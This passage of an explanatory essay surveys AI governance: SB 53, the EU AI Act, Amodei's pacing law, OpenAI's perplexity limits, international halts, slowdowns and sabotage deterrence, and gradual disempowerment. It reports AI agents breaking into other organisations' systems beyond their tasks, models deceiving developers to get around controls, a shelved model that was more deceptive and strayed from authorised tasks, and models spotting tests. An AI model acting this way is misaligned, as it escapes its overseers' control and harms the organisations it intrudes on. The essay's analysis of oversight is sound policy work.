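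The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but defines it as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A test that was meant to be sealed but reached the internet through a configuration error doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

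### California and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from using their models internally. They normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

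SB 53 mentions loss of control, but companies must report it only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test meant to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so any duty to report it would probably depend on the deception rule, and lawyers could argue for or against such a duty.

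The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. SB 53 also gives California no power to block a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

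The US federal government has no comparable law, but one of its orders has already led a developer to withdraw models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department cited undefined security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Anthropic withdrew both models and couldn't restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

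The federal government therefore has more power to stop a developer than California does, but it explains less about how it uses that power. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information on how the framework worked. People outside the government can't tell whether the June order reduced any risk of losing control, because they don't know what it was for.

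### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on jobs "are not enough". That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a federal law on the most advanced AI. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Each principle would give people a different ability.

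| Principle | What the law would require | What people could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Learn of a danger before release |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block them | Override a company's decision to go ahead |
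| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside each company with roughly an employee's access | Check that safeguards work as the company describes |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A much stronger model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next one | Study a model before it shapes its successor |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Set a boundary on capability itself |

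The power to block is the largest change to existing US law. Amodei would extend it to training and internal use, which would close the kind of gap that the EU's research exemption leaves. He also wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. The June order shows why a company might ask for one.

Officials would still face hard decisions under a defined process. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He would still rather have the government make those calls than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

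Lifland also doubts that safety-based thresholds should set the pace, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is less precise, since it slows harmless research along with dangerous research. But it is easier for an inspector to count chips than to judge whether a company's safety has improved enough to match its model's new abilities.

Amodei wants his federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies that comply would still have to pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, and with Amodei's view that liability alone can't ensure safety. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little when the possible damage far exceeds its assets.

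### What a waiting period would buy

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. Amodei points out that it comes in degrees. For years, companies have used AI to write code that filters training data, which worries few people. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and he thinks models may soon be able to do this. The waiting period is an attempt to separate these two cases.

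Lifland estimates that if every improved model from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. These figures are medians of very wide distributions. The gain in time is modest partly because people and older models would carry on with research during the wait.

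Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he estimates gains only two or three days. The postponement is longer but gains less because it happens once and the company's other research continues, whereas the wait applies to each new model.

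A 14-day wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks it would effectively limit the "recursive" part of self-improvement. That may matter more for control than the delay itself. Two weeks would have been long enough for AISI, which took up to three days to notice what its agents were doing, but not for OpenAI, which took about two months.

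The rule also needs to define what counts as a new model. Amodei's version would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Anthropic's own wait sensibly exempts safety and security work, but a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also help make the next model more capable.

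### A limit on how far AI may outgrow people

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They mainly propose a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than a slower pace, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Aguirre makes a similar argument based on the difference in speed between AI and people. Under OpenAI's proposal, the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

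If the limit worked, people could restrict the capability gap instead of trying to oversee systems however far ahead the companies made them. This would also protect nearly every other ability, since people can more easily understand, correct and stop a system that is not too far ahead of them.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

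loss = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes what those scores meant at two stages. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

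| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.76 | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kinds | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki also expects alignment to become harder to audit in the last range, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He proposes that companies agree not to pass a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

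Perplexity is attractive because it has tracked surprising new abilities without anyone having to predict them. But companies can't directly compare their scores. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.8 on a word, one that splits it into two tokens has a loss per token of 0.9, while one that splits it into three scores 0.6 and looks much more intelligent. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would fix this. But each company also tests on its own private code, so a fair comparison would need a shared secret text held by someone all the companies trust.

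Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has raised the harder problem that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns may be the more dangerous path. Companies do reinforcement learning after the stage that perplexity measures. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference in scores comes from reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, but these would be difficult to choose.

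Perplexity also doesn't compare an AI with people, which a limit "relative to people" requires. People are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token, but that skill isn't what makes someone an overseer. The success rates in Engels and colleagues' oversight games come closer to what Altman and Brockman want to limit, because those rates measure an AI against whoever is supposed to supervise it.

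Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But as Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, since a limit that moves only when companies prove their safeguards would still bind them. But it is a fair criticism of the text, because a company could meet its terms by judging its own proof.

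### Promises that companies can take back

Companies have already taken some of these steps without a law. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than those for METR's October review of the risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

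These evaluators can identify problems and report them publicly, but they can't stop anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, finds the comparison misleading. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they worked beside would eventually apply to join the company.

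The evidence so far is more favorable to the evaluators than Karpf expected. METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in the same month that its staff's new access became public. But this is weak evidence of how assessors will behave after five years of depending on a company for access. Amodei's law would make the access compulsory, which addresses Karpf's point about government backing but not the one about pay.

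The clearest example of voluntary restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters in September 2026, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving a finished product with competitors close behind was a real sacrifice. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The new model may well have met the standard that the old one missed, but OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made both release decisions.

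Anthropic's steps are just as easy to reverse, because the company could undo any of them at a board meeting. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei describes the 14-day wait and the training delay as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company has also moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

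Companies also change their minds about regulation. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called for minimal new regulatory burdens on AI about as capable as that year's systems, and opposed a patchwork of rules from 50 states. The two positions are compatible if AI was then still well short of superintelligence, but OpenAI was itself judging when stricter rules should begin.

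SB 53 makes some promises slightly harder to drop. A large developer that writes a commitment into its published framework must keep it or face a penalty. The developer can still amend the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public would at least know about the change.

A binding law would do more, because it would hold competitors to the same rule. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki thinks OpenAI should hold back further scaling on its own when necessary but can't do enough alone. A company that waits 60 days when its rivals don't may lose its lead, and with it the ability to set an example. Law can also permit companies to coordinate. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel.

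### Capture and expertise

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to steer the regulator meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf makes a fuller case from the opposite political direction. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which already runs the tests it wants the government to require of everyone else. Other sceptics doubt the danger itself and see such warnings as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

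A rule can be good even if the person proposing it stands to gain, so its details matter more than the motive. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would be a poor way to hold back small competitors. He also rejects protecting companies from lawsuits in return for compliance, a protection that a company trying to write its own rules would probably want. The danger of regulatory capture is greater in the parts still to be written, such as what counts as a significantly more capable model or how much safety is enough, because companies know the most about those questions and will have the most to say about the answers.

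People who raise the objection also draw different conclusions from it. Karpf wants stronger government, with agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforcing rules and making companies liable for harm. Trump dismissed the whole idea of pacing in September, calling it a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). But if the worry is capture, leaving companies alone doesn't solve it, because they then set every rule themselves.

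A regulator that can't understand a model has to take the company's word, which makes the regulator easy to capture even if no one intends it. The salaries that Karpf describes make it hard for governments to hire people who could challenge the company's claims. Even experts struggle, as AISI did when it misjudged the risk of giving its agents internet access.

Legislators can write rules that take less expertise to enforce. Without understanding how the AI works, an official can confirm that a company waited the required 60 days, disclosed an incident on time or kept a test system off the internet. But these rules don't cover problems that legislators didn't foresee. Harder decisions, such as whether to block a model that has passed every test its developer could devise, require inspectors who have the skill to disagree with the company and aren't paid by it.

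## Why does control depend on cooperation between states?

An official who can block a dangerous model in California has no authority over one in Beijing. Even if one company controls its AI well, people are still exposed to a comparable system that another company runs without safeguards. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of this "global version" of the control problem, in which people must keep every advanced AI under control because a single escape could pose a threat. ControlAI's campaign website, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for prohibiting the creation of superintelligence by "anyone, anywhere".

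The city's relays and emergency switch restrain only the AI that runs its power grid. They would not stop an AI in another country from hacking the price signals to make every electric car in the city charge at once.

Defenders might cope with uncontrolled AI systems if they controlled stronger ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, doubt that this would be enough. They argue that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may remain much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even if critical software can eventually be secured, AI may be able to attack it before that work is finished.

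### Can anyone limit computing power?

If the argument Yampolskiy cites about copies stripped of their safeguards is right, the global problem has no solution. But that argument holds only if the people running those copies can get enough computing power and nobody can stop them from getting it.

Unlike a computer file, a chip cannot be copied. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could use the supply chain to enforce caps on computation. He would build some of the limits into the chips, much as phones have built-in security features. Scher and colleagues note that training a leading model takes thousands of these chips.

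Restricted chips still get past existing limits, however. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so $10 billion would buy about 320,000 at that price. People can also rent chips, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

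Limits on chips also have less effect on models that are already public. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download, change and run it. In early December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the leading released models by some months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in first place among open-weight models on one independent index. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between open-weight models and the strongest existing models is larger.

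If that lag persists, an ability that a leading company now keeps behind safeguards will be available without them some months later. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Governments can still limit who trains the next model and how many copies of it run, but only if the countries that hold the chips act together.

### Three designs for restraining everyone

Researchers have proposed a halt, a negotiated slowdown, and a threat of sabotage. Each depends on whether states can find out what the others are doing.

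| Design | What states must check | How they would check it | What cheating would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody trains large models or does research that leads towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | A hidden cluster of chips or a secret research team |
| Negotiated slowdown | Companies advance no faster than agreed, and pause where agreed | Monitoring equipment in declared data centres, open research | A covert project using smuggled chips |
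| Threat of sabotage | No rival is close to superintelligence | Mostly intelligence gathering, with some inspections | A project that is hidden, heavily defended or placed among civilian buildings |

### A halt with inspectors

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition and govern it through a council that other powers could join. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. It would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models.

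Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Anyone trying to get there much sooner in secret would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to look for.

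Better algorithms would undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years, it would be 27 times lower, so the two-year project would take about four weeks. Progress can also come in jumps, and by the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold. The agreement therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect.

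Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that officials could interview the people with the necessary skills, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Interviews will reveal less as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will employ fewer people who might talk.

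The coalition would first respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project. The restrictions might last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include years of success in alignment research and expert agreement that the methods work.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. But they warned that governments had to act before anyone trained AI that could automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which takes more intrusive inspection. METR has since found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, so the 2025 draft may already be too weak.

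### A slowdown that both sides can watch

The AI Futures Project would let development continue slowly. Its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take the time it needs without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

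Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The plan's supporters expect a covert project on smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones, which is convincing only while the open projects are still advancing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the open projects would pause once their AI outperforms top experts. A covert project that didn't pause would then have time to catch up. If it had 1% of the world's computing power and its algorithms improved threefold a year, then in a little over four years it could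 do what the rest of the world's computing power could do at the start. Open research would make this easier because the covert project could read it. A long pause would therefore depend on inspectors finding such a project, not just on the project being small.

The plan puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he still prefers the plan to the alternatives.

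If talks fail because China is determined to race, the fallback is Plan B, which Lifland describes as the United States developing AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. Plan B needs no agreement, but China would see the efforts to slow it down as hostile, which would make a later agreement harder to reach.

### A threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to building superintelligence, just as nuclear powers deter one another by threatening to retaliate. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, explains that the sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and the use of insiders and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

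Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like this is already the default, because the largest training runs need large, conspicuous sites. States could make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects are too dangerous to tolerate, and allowing AI-assisted inspections. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

For deterrence to work, each government must believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would attack, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. Mowshowitz doubts that governments would believe all this. Several countries, including North Korea, bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop them, and built nuclear weapons. Leaders would find it much harder to tell when a project is about to produce superintelligence than when a country is about to have a bomb, so they would be tempted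 to ignore the threat.

A successful attack might also achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to delay a project by months, but companies keep backups, and Mowshowitz isn't confident that the delay would be even that long. He expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI does and checks more of the work.

Another problem is that AI agents can break into outside organisations' systems without anyone ordering them to, as agents from several companies did in 2026. If governments were threatening to sabotage each other's data centres, a government that found foreign AI agents in one of its own might have only hours to decide whether a rival had attacked it or had lost control of a test.

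### How much time can the American lead buy?

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that more than 1,300 people signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It also notes that the letter does not specify how to pace development. People who disagree about all three designs could therefore sign it.

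Amodei and Lifland both want to slow AI down, but disagree about how. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, but his November essay is mostly about domestic law. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

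Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a deal such as Plan A or the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

If the United States stops or slows down alone, it can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead before China catches up. Suppose it is six months ahead and China doesn't slow down. If American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in 12 months, by which time the Americans have made six months' worth of progress. Either way, they have delayed their own progress by six months.

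Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might buy about that much time. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not think a year or two would be enough for high confidence. Even Amodei's figure is longer than six months, so his plan also needs either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead.

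Export controls might lengthen the US lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, believes China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could set the pace alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying American models, as the US government alleges, slowing American development would also slow theirs. But if they also have good researchers and many chips, copying explains only part of their progress, and slowing down to find out how much would be risky.

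### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week but signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Their governments did announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

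By mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel could prevent a panicked response to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. But a government can only share information it has, and OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agents were doing.

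The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

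That promise is worthwhile, but it covers how AI is used in war, not how capable companies may make it. It is also almost impossible to check from outside. A foreign inspector can't watch a general approve a strike, and approval can be a formality when the machine proposes the target and the general has only a few seconds to decide.

These steps resemble the start of the staged process that Scher and colleagues recommend, in which governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. They do not limit training or provide for chip counts or inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

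### The case against cooperation

Some opponents of the halt fear the agreement more than the technology. It would require centralising the world's AI chips, monitoring what people train on them, and tracking researchers, possibly for decades. A government could use the same powers against its critics. A council led by the United States and China would also decide what everyone else may build.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To protect against abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is near. If it is far off or impossible, people would have accepted the agreement's surveillance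 for little benefit. The slowdown is easier to defend on this point, because each country would keep regulating its own companies.

Mistrust is another obstacle, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who thought that Washington wanted AI talks in September because it feared losing the race. Anthropic has proposed a conditional pause, which would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together under verification. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats this proposal as part of the company's long-term effort to position itself. On the American side, Bessent calls the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. Under an agreement, the US would give up that lead, and inspections might reveal secrets to a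 rival.

Arms control doesn't require trust if each side can check on the other, so the most serious objection to an agreement on AI is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model and scoring its answers, so training can look like ordinary use. Someone would also have to decide whether an unexplained gap in the records is an accounting error or a secret project, and a government that wants the agreement to survive has a reason to choose the innocent explanation.

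But inspectors only need to find a hidden project early enough for other states to respond before it is finished. Suppose they have an even chance of finding one in any six months. They would find about 94% of projects that took two years, but only about 10% of those that took four weeks. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, three more years of unrestricted research would shorten a two-year project to four weeks. An agreement that governments could enforce fairly well today might therefore be close to unenforceable by the end of 2029.

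## Can people control each AI system and still lose control of society?

Suppose governments reached an agreement they could enforce, and every AI system then did what its owner asked and stopped when told to. People could still lose control of society, because many decisions to use AI, each sensible on its own, could together leave most people with little say in how their society runs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they can't function without people. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but much of their influence comes from being needed. They easily overlook this second kind of influence because they have always had it. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds may weaken, even if no AI seeks power.

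### Economies, cultures and states that need people less

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, workers would have few tasks left to move to, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

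Companies would be under pressure to automate, because they could copy an AI worker for the price of computing power and wouldn't have to pay it a minimum wage. People may react before the technology arrives. A student who expects AI to take over accountancy has less reason to study it, which leaves fewer accountants and more reason to automate. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay wouldn't mean that workers were safe.

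Harmful ideas have always spread through culture, but an ideology that ruined the communities holding it eventually ran out of people to pass it on. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an ideology circulating however much it harmed people. A mild early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

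States have relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and had automated its security forces would need much less from its citizens, and could use surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their people. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but can't vote out their rulers. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains democratic,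 probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. The comparison therefore supports acting early, but doesn't show that democracy must fail once a state stops needing its people's work.

People might hope to use one institution to correct another. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that grew rich from AI could also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

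Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic and political influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment requires fewer assumptions. It would also be harder to notice because living standards could rise throughout.

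### Individuals, organisations and humanity

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and examine it at three social scales. An individual can lose control by losing a skill. In one experiment they cite, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Losing a skill matters when people need it to check the AI's work or to manage without the AI. Forgetting how to light a fire by rubbing sticks together is usually not a loss of control, because shops sell matches.

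An organisation can lose abilities in much the same way. In 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes instead of eleven. The company reduced its workforce, and service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted the cuts had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna could recover partly because it could still find people to hire. If every company had made the same cuts ten years earlier, there might have been few experienced people left to hire.

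Humanity has no chief executive who could reverse such a decision. Its goals emerge from billions of people persuading and imitating one another, and AI increasingly selects what they see. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014.

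Chin and colleagues offer better evidence from a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative positions, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. So turning off a system doesn't necessarily undo its influence. But an experiment on one platform can't show that a whole society's goals have drifted from what its people would choose.

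A further risk is that thousands of people who rely on similar models may make the same mistake at once, whereas many of their mistakes would differ if they made decisions separately. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses connect to their own software.

### An off switch that nobody can afford to use

The city that dismissed its dispatchers could still disconnect the AI running its power grid, but doing so would leave whole districts without power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the important question is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, since a formal right to do so may be useless.

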